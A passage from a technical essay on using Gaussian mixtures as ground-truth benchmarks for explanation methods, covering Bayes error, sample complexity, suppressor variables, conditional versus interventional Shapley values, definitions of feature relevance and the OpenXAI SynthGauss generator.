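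If x₂ is a noisy copy of x₁, made by adding independent noise, it still adds no information once x₁ is available, but the best classifier is unique again and uses x₁ alone. An explanation method that ranks features by their correlation with the label would wrongly credit x₂. A second measurement of the same underlying quantity, with its own error, does add information, because averaging the two measurements reduces the measurement error and lowers the Bayes error.

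The independence condition for pure noise is easy to violate by accident. Let x₁ have means 0 and 1 in the two components, let x₂ have mean 0 in both, and let both features have variance 1. If their correlation within each component is 0.8, then Δ² = 1/(1 − 0.8²) = 2.78, and the Bayes error drops from 31% with x₁ alone to 20% with both features. x₂ alone carries no information about the component, but the best classifier uses it to cancel part of the noise in x₁. Such a feature is called a suppressor variable, and a tester who generates "noise" features with a random covariance matrix will produce them.

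### Intrinsic and measured dimension

To build a component that has 100 measured features but varies in only r directions, the tester draws r independent Gaussian numbers z and sets x = μₖ + Aₖz, where Aₖ is a 100 × r matrix. The component's intrinsic dimension is then r if no column of Aₖ is a linear combination of the others. Different components can have different values of r, as in some tests of sparse autoencoders.

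Low intrinsic dimension can eliminate overlap between components. Two components that lie in different planes in three-dimensional space share at most a line, and a point sampled from either one has zero probability of falling on it. The best classifier makes no errors, even if the two means coincide. To restore some overlap, the tester adds noise of variance τ² in every direction, and τ then largely determines how much the components overlap. For example, if both components vary along the same directions and their means are 0.5 apart perpendicular to those directions, the Bayes error is 0.6% at τ = 0.1 and 31% at τ = 0.5.

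The number of directions that separate the components is distinct from both the number of measured features and the intrinsic dimension. Nowakowska and colleagues use the fact that K linearly independent means differ along only K − 1 directions, whatever the number of measured features. If two components have a common covariance, only one direction is relevant to classification, even if the data have 100 measured features and an intrinsic dimension of 10. An explanation of the classifier's predictions should identify only that direction, whereas an explanation of the data's structure should identify all ten.

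### Why noise features make learning harder

The best classifier gives a pure noise feature zero weight, but a trained one has to estimate that weight from a finite sample. Each estimate is slightly wrong, and the errors add up across the features.

A simple classifier shows how much harm this does. It has n labelled points, half from each of two equally common components, and knows that both components have identity covariance. It estimates each mean by averaging n/2 points, so the error variance in every feature is 2/n for each estimated mean and 4/n for the estimated difference δ̂ = μ̂₂ − μ̂₁. The classifier picks component 2 when the score δ̂ᵀ(x − m̂) is positive, where m̂ is the midpoint of the estimated means.

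For new points from component 1, this score is Gaussian. Its mean is about −Δ²/2, the same as with the true means, because the errors in δ̂ are as likely to point along the true difference as against it. Its standard deviation is the length of δ̂. The true difference contributes Δ² to the squared length and the d estimation errors contribute about 4/n each, giving Δ² + 4d/n. The probability of a positive score is therefore

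error ≈ Φ(−Δ² / (2√(Δ² + 4d/n)))

The approximation ignores the random variation of these quantities around their typical values and the small error in the midpoint. With Δ = 2 and d = n = 100, the square root is √8 = 2.83 and the error is Φ(−0.71), or about 24%, compared with an optimum of 16%. With the same Δ and 100 points, the error would be 17% for 10 features and 38% for 1,000.

The same calculation gives the cosine of the angle between δ̂ and the true difference, which measures how well the classifier recovers the planted direction. The cosine is about Δ/√(Δ² + 4d/n), so the error can also be written as Φ(−Δ/2 × cosine). In the example the cosine is 0.71, so even an explanation that described this classifier perfectly would differ considerably from the rule that generated the data.

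This loss depends on d and n only through the ratio d/n, so a tester can keep it constant by increasing the number of samples n in proportion to the number of features d. At Δ = 2, the classifier needs about 12 samples per feature to come within one percentage point of the Bayes error. If the tester raises d while holding n fixed, the recovery score may fall because of a worse classifier rather than a worse explanation method.

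The formula is the same whether one feature carries the whole shift or all 100 share it, but a classifier that selects features can do better when one feature carries it. At d = n = 100, each estimated difference has a standard error of 0.2. A single informative feature with a shift of 2 stands out, since the largest of the 99 noise estimates exceeds 0.8 in fewer than 1% of datasets. When all features share the shift, each true difference is only as large as the standard error, and no selection rule can reliably find them. *Statistical Inference in Classification of High-dimensional Gaussian Mixture* (Huang and Zeng, 2024) analyses the classification error and feature selection of regularised classifiers when n and d grow in a fixed ratio. Its main example is logistic regression with a penalty on the absolute size of the weights, which sets many weights to zero.

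The training loss also matters. In *High Dimensional Classification via Regularized and Unregularized Empirical Risk Minimization*, Mai and Liao (2019) derived precise errors for linear classifiers trained on a two-component Gaussian mixture with many features. They found that squared error was the best loss at every sample size, both without regularisation and with a penalty on the squared weights.

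### Mixtures that no sample can resolve

Methods that look for structure in unlabelled data face a difficulty that the labelled classifier above did not, because two different mixtures can have the same density. A family of distributions gives identifiable mixtures if any two mixtures with the same density differ only in the order of their components. Without identifiability, no method can determine which of the matching mixtures the tester planted, even from an infinite sample.

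If a single yes/no feature equals 1 with probability 0.2 in one component and 0.8 in another, and the components are equally common, the data look exactly like those from one component with probability 0.5. Continuous distributions can have the same problem. Holzmann, Munk and Gneiting, in *Identifiability of finite mixtures of elliptical distributions*, give the example of a triangular density centred at 0 with half-width 1. It equals a mixture of three narrower triangular densities, two with half-width 2/3 centred at ±1/3 and weighted 4/9 each, and one with half-width 1/3 centred at 0 and weighted 1/9.

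Gaussian mixtures are identifiable if the number of components is finite. Teicher (1963), in *Identifiability of Finite Mixtures*, proved this for one-dimensional Gaussians and for gamma distributions. The restriction to finite mixtures matters because a Gaussian with variance 2 is also an infinite mixture of Gaussians with variance 1 whose means follow a standard Gaussian. Yakowitz (1969), in *A Consistent Estimator for the Identification of Finite Mixtures*, reports a general criterion that he had proved with John Spragins. Finite mixtures from a family are identifiable exactly when the family is linearly independent, meaning that no member is a weighted sum of finitely many others, with negative weights allowed. Gaussians in any number of dimensions meet the criterion, while uniform and binomial distributions do not. Testers who want heavier tails can use multivariate t distributions,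 since Holzmann and colleagues showed that their finite mixtures are identifiable even if the components differ in how heavy their tails are.

Even when a mixture is identifiable, learning its components may take an impractical amount of data. *Tight Bounds on the Hardness of Learning Simple Nonparametric Mixtures* (2022) considers two one-dimensional components, each a Gaussian convolved with an unknown distribution on a short interval. Even if a method is given both intervals and they do not touch, the number of samples it needs to learn each component to accuracy ε grows faster than any power of 1/ε. A test with loosely specified components therefore needs many more samples than one with plain Gaussians.

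### Components too close for the sample

For two Gaussians in one dimension, the number of samples needed depends strongly on the gap between the means. Hardt and Price (2014), in *Tight Bounds for Learning a Mixture of Two Gaussians*, assume that neither weight is close to zero and that the means and variances are all unknown. Estimating the means to within εσ, where σ is the standard deviation of the whole mixture, can take on the order of ε⁻¹² samples. If the means are at least a fixed fraction of σ apart, on the order of ε⁻² samples are enough, the same rate as with labelled data.

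The twelfth power comes from the sixth moment, the average of x⁶. In 1894 Karl Pearson fitted two Gaussians to measurements of crabs by matching the first five moments. He found two valid solutions and chose the one whose sixth moment was closer to the data's. Some pairs of mixtures differ so little in their sixth moments that only a very large sample can distinguish them.

Hardt and Price's algorithm can separate two components with equal variances using on the order of (σ²/Δ²)⁶ points, where σ² is the variance of the whole mixture and Δ is the distance between the means. For equal weights and component standard deviations of 1, this is about 4 at Δ = 1, 5,900 at Δ = 0.5 and 18 million at Δ = 0.25. The theorem omits a constant factor, so these values show how fast the sample size grows, not how many points to use. Hardt and Price also prove that, for a fixed number of components K, some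 mixtures require at least about ε^−(6K−2) points, or ε⁻¹⁶ for three components.

Their bound for two components depends only logarithmically on the number of features, but they measure accuracy one feature at a time, relative to the feature with the largest variance. If the tester spreads a fixed Δ over many features, the gap in each becomes tiny and the guarantee is of little use.

In *Settling the Polynomial Learnability of Mixtures of Gaussians*, Moitra and Valiant (2010) cover mixtures with any number of components and arbitrary covariances. They require every weight to be at least ε and every two components to have a statistical distance (1 minus the area under both density curves) of at least ε. For fixed K, the sample size and running time then grow only polynomially with d and 1/ε, although the exponent increases with K. They also construct pairs of K-component mixtures that meet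 these conditions at ε = 1/K and have clearly different components, yet whose overall densities differ by only about e^(−K/30). This has little effect on the sample size needed for ten components, but for 300 it implies that telling the two mixtures apart takes a sample of the order of e¹⁰, or 22,000.

If all components are equally common and have identity covariance, the critical separation is much smaller than early algorithms needed. *On Learning Mixtures of Well-Separated Gaussians* (Regev and Vijayaraghavan, 2017) shows that a Δ of order √(log K) between every pair of components is necessary and sufficient for learning the means from polynomially many points.

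The earliest guarantee of this kind, in Dasgupta's *Learning Mixtures of Gaussians*, has stricter conditions. It assumes that all components share one covariance matrix, that no weight is far below 1/K, and that every pair has a c-separation above ½. With high probability, his algorithm then finds every centre to within ε√d times the largest standard deviation in any direction. For identity covariance, c = ½ means Δ = 0.5√d, which is the mixture at the start of this section. Dasgupta describes such components as overlapping significantly, but with 100 features Δ is 5 and the Bayes error is 0.6%. His condition is sufficient for one fast algorithm to work, but it is not necessary for recovery. He notes that the algorithm can handle closer components if given more time.

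### Grouping points without labels in many dimensions

When the number of features is comparable to the number of points, there can be a sharp limit below which no clustering method does better than guessing. Lesieur, De Bacco and colleagues (2016), in *Phase transitions and optimal algorithms in high-dimensional Gaussian mixture clustering*, calculated it with methods from statistical physics. They assumed equally common components with identity covariance and centres drawn at random from a Gaussian. The clustering method knows all of this, including the number of components and the typical separation, but not the centres or the labels. For two components, the limit is

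Δ² = 4√(d/n)

At d = n this gives Δ = 2. A labelled sample of 100 points with 100 features therefore allows a classifier with 24% error, while the same points without labels are at the limit. The next table applies Lesieur and colleagues' equations to Δ = 2 and d = 100. The equations hold as d and n go to infinity, so the change is more gradual in samples of this size.

| Points n | Error with known means | Error with means estimated from labelled points | Lowest error when grouping unlabelled points |
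|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 15.9% | 24.0% | 50% |
| 400 | 15.9% | 18.6% | 21.6% |
| 1,000 | 15.9% | 17.0% | 18.1% |
| 10,000 | 15.9% | 16.0% | 16.1% |

With more components, computing time becomes a separate obstacle. Lesieur and colleagues found that when K exceeds 4 + 2√(n/d), the known fast algorithms fail at some separations where the data contain enough information to cluster better than chance. *Information-theoretic bounds and phase transitions in clustering, sparse PCA, and submatrix localization* (2016) also reports that clustering with many components is possible in principle at separations too small for spectral methods, which use the main directions of variation in the data. *Computational lower bounds in latent models* (2025) supports the existence of such a barrier for K up to about √n. For larger K, it finds a lower barrier than Lesieur and colleagues had conjectured, at Δ² of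 order √d.

The gap can be very large when there are more components than features. In *The low-degree sample complexity of clustering Gaussian mixtures*, Carpentier and Verzelen (2026) studied randomly placed centres and algorithms that compute polynomials of limited degree from the data. For 316 components in 100 dimensions with only a small separation, these algorithms need about 100 million points by their formula, while an algorithm with unlimited time would need about 5,500. Both figures leave out constants and slowly growing factors. The limit on polynomials is strong evidence, but not proof, of a similar limit on fast algorithms in general. Carpentier and Verzelen note that a standard conjecture connecting the two was recently disproved.

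### Computing a ceiling with an oracle

The theorems rarely give a usable number for a particular test, because they leave out constants or assume very large samples. The tester can get one by running an oracle, a reference solver that is given only the same sample as the model and the mixture family, including the number of components and any restriction on their covariances.

1. Compute the Bayes error from the true parameters.
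2. Fit the known family to the training sample. If the sample has labels, the oracle uses the averages and covariances within each component. Otherwise it can use expectation–maximisation (EM), which alternates between computing responsibilities from the current parameters and re-estimating the parameters with the responsibilities as weights.
3. Derive an explanation from the fitted parameters in the same way as the planted explanation follows from the true ones. Compute its recovery score, and measure the accuracy of the fitted classifier on new points.
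4. Repeat with fresh samples at every setting of overlap, dimension and sample size, and average the results.

Suppose the recovery score is the cosine between the estimated and true weights, and two components with 100 features have Δ = 2. An oracle that averages labelled points scores about 0.71 with 100 points and 0.95 with 1,000. An explanation method that scores 0.70 nearly matches the oracle with 100 points but falls far below it with 1,000.

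Without labels, the starting point of the fit matters. Laine and Tomlin fitted their 20-component mixture with a model of the right form, starting from random parameters. In all five runs, the fitted model used only about 12 components, although the true components were far apart. Using those fits as the ceiling would set it much too low. Starting EM from the true parameters largely avoids this problem, and comparing the result with random starts shows how much of the shortfall comes from the search and how much from the sample. Kwon and Caramanis (2020) show in *EM Algorithm is Sample-Optimal for Learning Mixtures of Well-Separated Gaussians* that about Kd/ε² points are enough to estimate the parameters of well-separated spherical components to accuracy ε.

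A solver needs more than a good fit to the overall density to qualify as an oracle. *Near-optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Robust Learning of Gaussians Mixtures* (2017) shows that learning the density of any K-component Gaussian mixture to accuracy ε takes about Kd²/ε² points. Learning the individual components takes far more points in Hardt and Price's worst cases, because mixtures with different components can have almost the same density.

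The ceiling also depends on what other information the oracle is given. If one feature out of 100 carries the whole shift, an explanation method that favours sparse answers can beat an oracle that only averages points. The tester should then give the oracle the number of informative features and have it select them. A strict ceiling on average performance requires an oracle that is given the distribution from which the tester drew the parameters, and that averages its predictions over all parameter values, weighted by their probability given the sample. *Learning Gaussian Mixtures with Generalised Linear Models* (2021) derives the resulting classification error for labelled data in many dimensions, where K components share a spherical covariance and have means drawn from a known Gaussian.

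## Deciding which explanation counts as true

A tester who builds a Gaussian mixture knows its weights, means and covariances, but several different explanations of the same prediction follow from them. The main candidates are:

- component membership, meaning the component that a point came from or the responsibility of each component
- the features whose distribution differs between components
- the weights of the Bayes-optimal rule, the classifier with the lowest possible error
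- the Shapley values of that rule, which depend on how the calculation fills in the features it treats as unknown

Conditional Shapley values draw the unknown features from their distribution given the known ones, while interventional Shapley values draw them from their overall distribution. In the examples that follow, the model is the Bayes-optimal rule, so any disagreement between the candidates comes from their definitions and not from poor training.

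Component membership is a suitable ground truth for methods that look for structure in unlabelled data. Grading such a method against the responsibilities is safer than grading it against the component that the generator recorded, because a point from one component can land in a region where another is more common, and a method given only the point cannot detect this.

### A feature that helps only in combination

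*Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) uses a small mixture in which the candidate explanations differ. Its two equally common components are the classes +1 and −1, with means (1, 0) and (−1, 0). Within each component, x₁ has variance 0.8, x₂ has variance 0.5 and their correlation is 0.8. The distribution of x₂ is the same in both components, so a classifier that uses only x₂ is wrong half the time.

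The components share a covariance matrix Σ, so the log odds are linear, as in the earlier derivation of the Bayes error. Unequal weights would change only the constant b:

log odds = wᵀx + b, where w = Σ⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋) and b = log(π₊/π₋) − ½(μ₊ + μ₋)ᵀw

In this mixture b is zero. The difference between the means is (2, 0), so w is twice the first column of Σ⁻¹, or (6.94, −7.03). Dividing w by its length does not change any classification and gives weights of about (0.70, −0.71), so the rule relies on x₂ as heavily as on x₁.

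x₂ is a suppressor variable: it reduces the error because its noise is correlated with the noise in x₁. Given x₂, the expected noise in x₁ is 1.01x₂. Subtracting this estimate from x₁ leaves a signal of ±1 and lowers the noise variance from 0.8 to 0.29. The error falls from 13.2% with x₁ alone to 3.1% with both features.

At the point (0.5, 1), the positive class has a probability of 78% given x₁ alone, but 3% given both features. The probability falls because a high x₂ suggests that noise has pushed x₁ up.

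Martin and Haufe (2026) give a medical version in *cc-Shapley*. A patient eats breakfast before a blood glucose test. The reading is 85 + 0.4 × carbohydrates, plus 40 if the patient has diabetes, plus noise with standard deviation 10. 15% of patients have diabetes, regardless of what they eat. A reading of 130 after 30 units of carbohydrate means a 97% chance of diabetes, but the same reading after 100 units means a chance below 0.1%. For a given reading, a good model must therefore predict a lower chance of diabetes when the patient ate more carbohydrates, even though a large breakfast does not protect anyone from the disease.

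### Conditional expectations and exact Shapley values

Conditional Shapley values require the model's average output given any subset S of known features. In a Gaussian mixture, the tester can obtain the distribution of the remaining features, C, in two steps. The first step conditions each component separately with the standard Gaussian formulas:

mean: mₖ = μₖ,C + Σₖ,CS Σₖ,SS⁻¹ (x_S − μₖ,S)

covariance: Vₖ = Σₖ,CC − Σₖ,CS Σₖ,SS⁻¹ Σₖ,SC

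The subscripts mark the rows and columns for the known and unknown features. (Liu and colleagues print a plus sign in the covariance formula, but it should be a minus sign, because knowing some features can only reduce the variance of the others.) The second step replaces each weight πₖ with the component's responsibility given the known features alone.

Suppose only x₁ = 0.5 is known for the point (0.5, 1). The positive component then predicts x₂ = −0.32, because 0.5 is below its mean for x₁. The negative component predicts 0.95. Their responsibilities are 0.777 and 0.223, so the conditional mean of x₂ is −0.03. Treating the mixture as one Gaussian with the same overall covariance would give 0.14, which has the wrong sign.

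The Shapley calculation needs four averages of the output f(x) = 0.70x₁ − 0.71x₂. With no features known, the average is 0. Knowing x₁ raises it to 0.376. Knowing only x₂ leaves it at 0, because the expected value of x₁ rises with x₂ by just enough to cancel the negative weight. With both known, the output is −0.360. Each feature's score is its average effect over the two orders:

φ₁ = ½(0.376 − 0) + ½(−0.360 − 0) = 0.01

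φ₂ = ½(0 − 0) + ½(−0.360 − 0.376) = −0.37

So at this point the conditional Shapley value is close to zero for the only feature that differs between the classes. For the interventional values in a linear model, adding feature j changes the average output by wⱼ(xⱼ − E[xⱼ]) regardless of which other features are known, so the scores are 0.35 for x₁ and −0.71 for x₂.

If the model is linear, the average output follows from the conditional means, so the Shapley values are exact. For a neural network, the tester can draw samples from the conditional mixture, which leaves sampling error but avoids the error of estimating the distribution.

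A set of d features has 2^d subsets, which is 1,024 for 10 features, about a million for 20 and about a billion for 30. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) report that computing all the scores for a linear model and a single Gaussian takes on the order of d³2^d operations. They also found a way to do most of this computation only once, because the conditional mean of a Gaussian is linear in the known features and the same matrices apply to every data point. In a mixture, the tester can reuse each component's matrices but has to recompute the responsibilities for every point and subset.

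Pure noise features do not add to this computation when the tester explains the optimal rule. They have zero weight and are independent of everything else, so their Shapley values are zero and leaving them out does not change the other scores. A mixture with 10 relevant features and 90 noise features needs only 1,024 subsets. A trained network usually has small nonzero weights on the noise features, so leaving them out gives only approximate scores.

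### Scores for the suppressor

Wilming and colleagues derived formulas for the scores that common explanation methods assign in this mixture. The table gives their values for the variances and correlation above, with two corrections described below. For scores that depend on the input, it uses the point (0.5, 1).

| Method | Score for x₁ | Score for x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.70 | −0.71 |
| Permutation importance (rise in squared error) | 1.91 | 0.51 |
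| Setting the feature's weight to zero (rise in squared error) | 1.02 | 0.25 |
| Partial dependence | 0.35 | −0.71 |
| Integrated gradients, baseline (0, 0) | 0.35 | −0.71 |
| Interventional SHAP | 0.35 | −0.71 |
| Conditional SHAP | 0.01 | −0.37 |
| Average output given the feature's value | 0.38 | 0 |
| Pattern | 0.91 | 0 |

The gradient of a linear rule is its weight vector, and LIME's coefficients are approximately proportional to it. The suppressor, x₂, can even have a larger weight than x₁. With variances of 1 and 0.15 and a correlation of −0.8, its weight is more than twice that of x₁, so keeping only the top-ranked features would not remove it.

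Permutation importance shuffles one feature's values among the data points and measures the loss of performance. This breaks the feature's link to the label and also to the other features. The formulas of Wilming and colleagues use squared error, but the misclassification rate shows the effect more directly. Shuffling x₂ raises it from 3% to 19%, while a rule without x₂ has a rate of 13%. The model does worse than that rule because it subtracts a noise estimate that belongs to another point.

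A partial dependence plot shows the average output as one feature changes while the others follow their overall distribution. The line for x₂ has a slope of −0.71. If the average instead covers only the points that actually have a given value of x₂, the line is flat. Counterfactual explanations, which give the smallest change that would alter the decision, also involve the suppressor. From (0.5, 1), the nearest point on the decision boundary is (0.75, 0.74), so the explanation would lower x₂ by about as much as it raises x₁.

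The pattern method, which Stefan Haufe and colleagues proposed in 2014 for linear models of brain recordings, scores each feature by its covariance with the model's output. For the optimal rule, w = Σ⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋), so multiplying by Σ gives back the difference between the means. Using the covariance of the whole mixture changes only the scale. The pattern is therefore zero for every feature whose mean is the same in both components. (The published score for x₁ is 0.20 because it leaves out the variance between the components. The published formula for integrated gradients also differs from the standard one, which the table uses. Neither change affects whether x₂ gets a nonzero score.)

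According to Wilming and colleagues, some methods give x₂ a score of zero because they account for correlations in the data. But accounting for correlations is not enough, since conditional SHAP uses the full distribution and still gives x₂ a large score. The methods that return zero relate each feature to the output separately, without holding the other feature fixed.

### The case for requiring an association

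In *Explainable AI needs formalization*, Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026) argue that a nonzero score should imply a statistical association between the feature and the target. They call this the statistical association property. By this standard, every nonzero score for x₂ in the table is a false positive.

A doctor may compare the features an explanation highlights with medical knowledge to decide whether to trust a diagnosis, and a scientist may treat them as candidates for further study. Both uses assume that a highlighted feature is related to the outcome. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (Wilming, Budding and colleagues, 2021) describes a disease marker whose normal level differs between the sexes, although the disease is equally common in both. A model can diagnose more accurately by subtracting each sex's normal level. A clinician who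 sees that sex influenced the model may wrongly conclude that sex is a risk factor.

Haufe and colleagues trace the problem to the way researchers develop explanation methods. Many start with an algorithm and then look for uses, without defining what a correct explanation is. LIME, for instance, has no definition of the right features apart from the algorithm's own output. Tests that remove highly ranked features don't provide a definition either, because removing a suppressor also makes predictions worse. A method that highlights suppressors can therefore appear faithful. Human judges may reject a correct explanation if it relies on a pattern they don't know. Haufe and colleagues want researchers to start with users' questions and turn each into a formal criterion before designing a method. They would then test the method, first by mathematical analysis and then on data with a known answer.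 Benchmarks built on the association criterion already exist for images and text.

The criterion gives only a necessary condition, so it identifies features that should score zero but not how much the others should score. A very small change in the data can also change which scores count as errors. If the means of x₂ were 0.01 and −0.01 instead of zero, the optimal weights would hardly change, but x₂ would be associated with the class and its large score would no longer count as an error. Wilming and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know what score would be correct in such a case.

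The other weakness of the association criterion is that it misses features that are informative only in combination. Martin and Haufe concede this, giving an example in which the target is the product of two independent features. With values of ±1, neither feature alone helps predict the product, but together they determine it. A tester can build the same structure into a mixture of four equally common components centred at (1, 1), (−1, −1), (1, −1) and (−1, 1), labelling the first two A and the others B. If the components all have the same round shape, each feature has the same distribution in both classes. The criterion would then require a score of zero for both features, although no classifier could beat chance without using both.

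### The case for reporting what the model uses

In *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) ask instead how a model's inputs produce its output. They separate a real-world feature, such as a patient's blood pressure, from the number entered into the model. The input numbers cause the output regardless of the causal relationships in the patient, and anyone with access to the model can change one number and observe the effect. They therefore argue that an explanation should use interventional expectations. By this standard, the score for x₂ in the suppressor mixture is correct. Raising x₂ by 1 while holding x₁ fixed lowers the log odds by 7.03, and a developer who deleted x₂ because an explanation gave it a score of zero would raise the error from 3% to 13%.

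A main objection to conditional Shapley values is that they can give credit to a feature the model ignores. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are always equal, each is 0 or 1 with probability ½, and the model is f(x₁, x₂) = x₁. Knowing x₂ reveals x₁, so it changes the expected output. When both features are 1, the conditional Shapley value of x₂ is ¼, while its interventional value is 0.

Interventional expectations also have a drawback, because they combine feature values that may never occur together, such as a very high x₁ with a very low x₂ in the mixture above. This is harmless for a linear rule, but a neural network has not been trained on such inputs, so its output there may be arbitrary.

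An accurate explanation of a model can also be easy to misread. In another example from Haufe and colleagues, x₁ = y − x₂, where y is the target and x₂ is independent of it. Suppose y is job performance, x₁ is a test score and x₂ is a protected attribute that lowers the score without affecting performance. The optimal model computes x₁ + x₂, which equals y. Giving the attribute a weight of 1 cancels its effect on the test score, so the model's output is independent of the attribute. If a regulator took that weight as evidence of discrimination and had the attribute removed, the model would be left relying on the biased test score.

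Haufe and colleagues accept that users need different information. A developer who wants to drop unused inputs needs the full list of features that affect the output. A regulator also needs to know whether a protected attribute adds information about the target or removes a bias from another feature. The regulator cannot tell which from the model's weights alone, because the answer depends on how the features and the target are related in the data.

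### Five definitions of an irrelevant feature

*Null importance* (Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye, 2026) compares definitions of an irrelevant feature and concludes that none is correct for every purpose. The table applies five of these definitions to the suppressor mixture. Its last column adds an exact copy of x₁ that the model ignores, as in the example from Janzing and colleagues.

| A feature is irrelevant if … | x₁ | Suppressor x₂ | Unused copy of x₁ |
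|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal: it is independent of the label | Relevant | Irrelevant | Relevant |
| Conditional: it is independent of the label once the other features are known | Relevant | Relevant | Irrelevant |
| Risk-based: removing it does not raise the lowest achievable error | Relevant | Relevant | Irrelevant |
| Functional: changing this input never changes the model's output | Relevant | Relevant | Irrelevant |
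| Causal: changing it in the world does not change the label | Irrelevant | Irrelevant | Irrelevant |

The marginal definition, which matches the association criterion, reverses the functional definition's labels for both the suppressor and the copy. Adding the copy would also change x₁'s own label under the conditional and risk-based definitions, because the copy could replace x₁.

The causal row is the same throughout because the generator picks a component first and then draws the features from it, so changing a feature afterwards cannot change the component. A tester who wants features that cause the label has to generate the features first and compute the label from them.

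Martin and Haufe propose a causal change to Shapley values that would stop them from crediting suppressors. When measuring what a feature adds to a set of known features, the calculation treats the known features as if someone had set their values in the real world. If someone sets a patient's glucose level artificially, it no longer carries information about diabetes, so breakfast, the suppressor, cannot help to interpret it and gets a score of zero. Unlike a criterion based on single features, this version can still credit features that are informative only in combination. The method requires a diagram of which variables cause which. The density of a mixture does not provide one, so the tester has to specify it as part of the generator.

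In some mixtures, the marginal, conditional, risk-based and functional definitions all select the same features. This happens if two components share a covariance matrix and the features are independent within each component. The optimal weight of feature j is then the difference between its means divided by its variance, which is zero exactly when the feature has the same distribution in both components. If a tester starts with such a mixture and then adds correlations, any new disagreement about which features matter comes from the correlations.

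### How the choice reverses a method's grade

Chen and colleagues describe the choice between interventional and conditional Shapley values as one between being "true to the model" and "true to the data". They trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, using 25,535 participants in a US health survey. Body mass index was not an input to the model, so its interventional Shapley value was zero, but its conditional value was nonzero because body mass index is correlated with features the model used.

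They then tested both versions on two tasks. The first used a logistic regression that predicted loan defaults. For each applicant, they ranked the features by Shapley value and replaced up to ten of them with their averages, one at a time. The predicted risk fell much further with the interventional ranking. This was almost guaranteed, because setting a feature to its average in a linear model changes the log odds by exactly the negative of its interventional Shapley value, so no other ranking could lower the risk faster.

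The second task used real measurements of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients. Chen and colleagues picked 40 genes at random, added up their activity with some noise to simulate a drug response, and fitted a lasso, a linear model that sets many weights to zero. Here the conditional values found more of the 40 genes. A lasso often keeps one gene from a correlated group and drops the rest, and the gene it keeps may not be one of the 40. Conditional values spread the credit over the whole group, including the genes the lasso dropped.

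The tester could also change the model instead of the explanation. With an elastic net, which tends to share weight among correlated features, the interventional values recovered more of the planted genes than with the lasso. Fitting the elastic net took seconds, while estimating the matrices for the conditional values took six hours.

An explanation can be "true to the data" in this sense and still fail the association criterion. Conditional Shapley values help when the planted features have correlated neighbours, but they give the suppressor in Wilming and colleagues' mixture a score of −0.37 at the point (0.5, 1).

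The suppressor mixture shows the reversal with a single recovery score, the cosine between a method's scores and the planted explanation.

| Method | Planted explanation: difference between the means | Planted explanation: weights of the optimal rule |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Pattern | 1.00 | 0.70 |

The data, the model and the two sets of scores are the same in both columns. A tester who counts only the difference between the means as true would report that the pattern method is perfect and the gradient is flawed, while a tester who counts the weights as true would report the opposite. Raskutti and colleagues recommend comparing methods only when they are known to target the same definition of relevance. With a synthetic mixture, the tester can also compute several answer keys and report each method's score against all of them, labelling the one the method was designed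 to match.

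## Planting a different rule in each component

Many data sets with a known answer use one labelling rule for every point. If the log odds are 2x₁ − x₂ everywhere, the correct gradient is the same everywhere, and a method that returned the same scores for every point could pass the test. LIME, Shapley values and gradients are supposed to explain individual predictions, so they need a harder test, such as a mixture in which each component has its own rule. The right answer then changes from point to point, and the tester knows it wherever it is clear which component a point came from.

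Akhavan Rahnama (2023) points out in *The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations and How to Tackle It* that several popular synthetic data sets have the same true explanation at every point. For *Axiomatic Explainer Globalness via Optimal Transport*, Hill, Bone and colleagues (2024) built a data set where the explanation varies. It has two features and two equally large Gaussian clusters, and a different feature separates the classes in each cluster. A method that ranks the same feature first for every point can be right for only half of them. SAGE, a global method that gives all points the same scores, had low accuracy, while integrated gradients identified the relevant feature most often.

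Planting different rules can also show whether a method finds groups of similar explanations. *ExplainReduce* (2025) describes a procedure that condenses many local explanations into a few linear models. Its synthetic test has four clusters, each with a random linear rule and added noise. The procedure recovered coefficients close to the planted ones and matched most test points to the right rule.

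### How SynthGauss generates data

Agarwal, Ley and colleagues (2022), in *OpenXAI*, describe a software library for comparing attribution methods. Its generator, SynthGauss, works in four steps.

1. It places the centres of K clusters on different axes, at (κ, 0, 0, …), (0, κ, 0, …) and so on. The defaults are 10 clusters, 20 features and κ = 6.
2. It draws the points of each cluster from a Gaussian with identity covariance, so the features are independent within a cluster.
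3. For each cluster k, it draws a mask mₖ of zeros and ones, in which each entry is 1 with probability 0.25. It also draws a weight vector wₖ with entries between −1 and 1.
4. It multiplies the mask and the weights entry by entry and computes (mₖ ⊙ wₖ)ᵀx for each point x in the cluster. A function such as the sigmoid, which converts any number into a probability, turns this score into a label.

The mask is the planted explanation for every point in its cluster. With the default settings, it selects five of the 20 features on average. About 3% of data sets with ten clusters contain an empty mask, which leaves a cluster with no relevant features. A tester should therefore check the masks before using the data.

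The default clusters hardly overlap. Any two centres are 6√2, or 8.49, apart, and the best possible classifier for two equally weighted clusters would misassign about one point in 90,000. Agarwal and colleagues note that a smaller κ tends to make the classification problem more complex. A smaller κ also increases the overlap. At κ = 2, the error rate for each pair is 7.9%, and every cluster has nine equally close neighbours.

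### The theorem and its assumptions

Agarwal and colleagues wanted to rule out a problem with earlier benchmarks, in which an accurate model could rely on features that were merely correlated with the planted ones. The test would then penalise an explanation that correctly reported this. Their theorem states that the most accurate model will follow the planted explanation in every cluster if the data meet three conditions:

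- The features are independent of each other.
- Points in different clusters are much farther apart than points in the same cluster.
- Each cluster has a unique true explanation, meaning that its labels depend on a particular subset of features with a clear order of importance.

The proof is by contradiction. It supposes that the most accurate model ranks the features differently from the planted rule in some cluster. It then asserts that a model with the planted ranking would be more accurate, which is impossible.

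That assertion is not true in general, because accuracy depends only on the predicted classes. A model that outputs exactly 0 or 1, with the boundaries in the right places, is as accurate as any other, but its gradient is zero almost everywhere and gives no ranking. A cluster's position can also make its rule almost irrelevant to accuracy. Suppose the first cluster's mask includes x₁ with a weight of 0.9, and the generator uses the raw feature values. The average score is then 0.9 × 6 = 5.4, so nearly every point in the cluster is on the positive side. A model can ignore the planted rule and predict "positive" for the whole cluster with almost no loss of accuracy.

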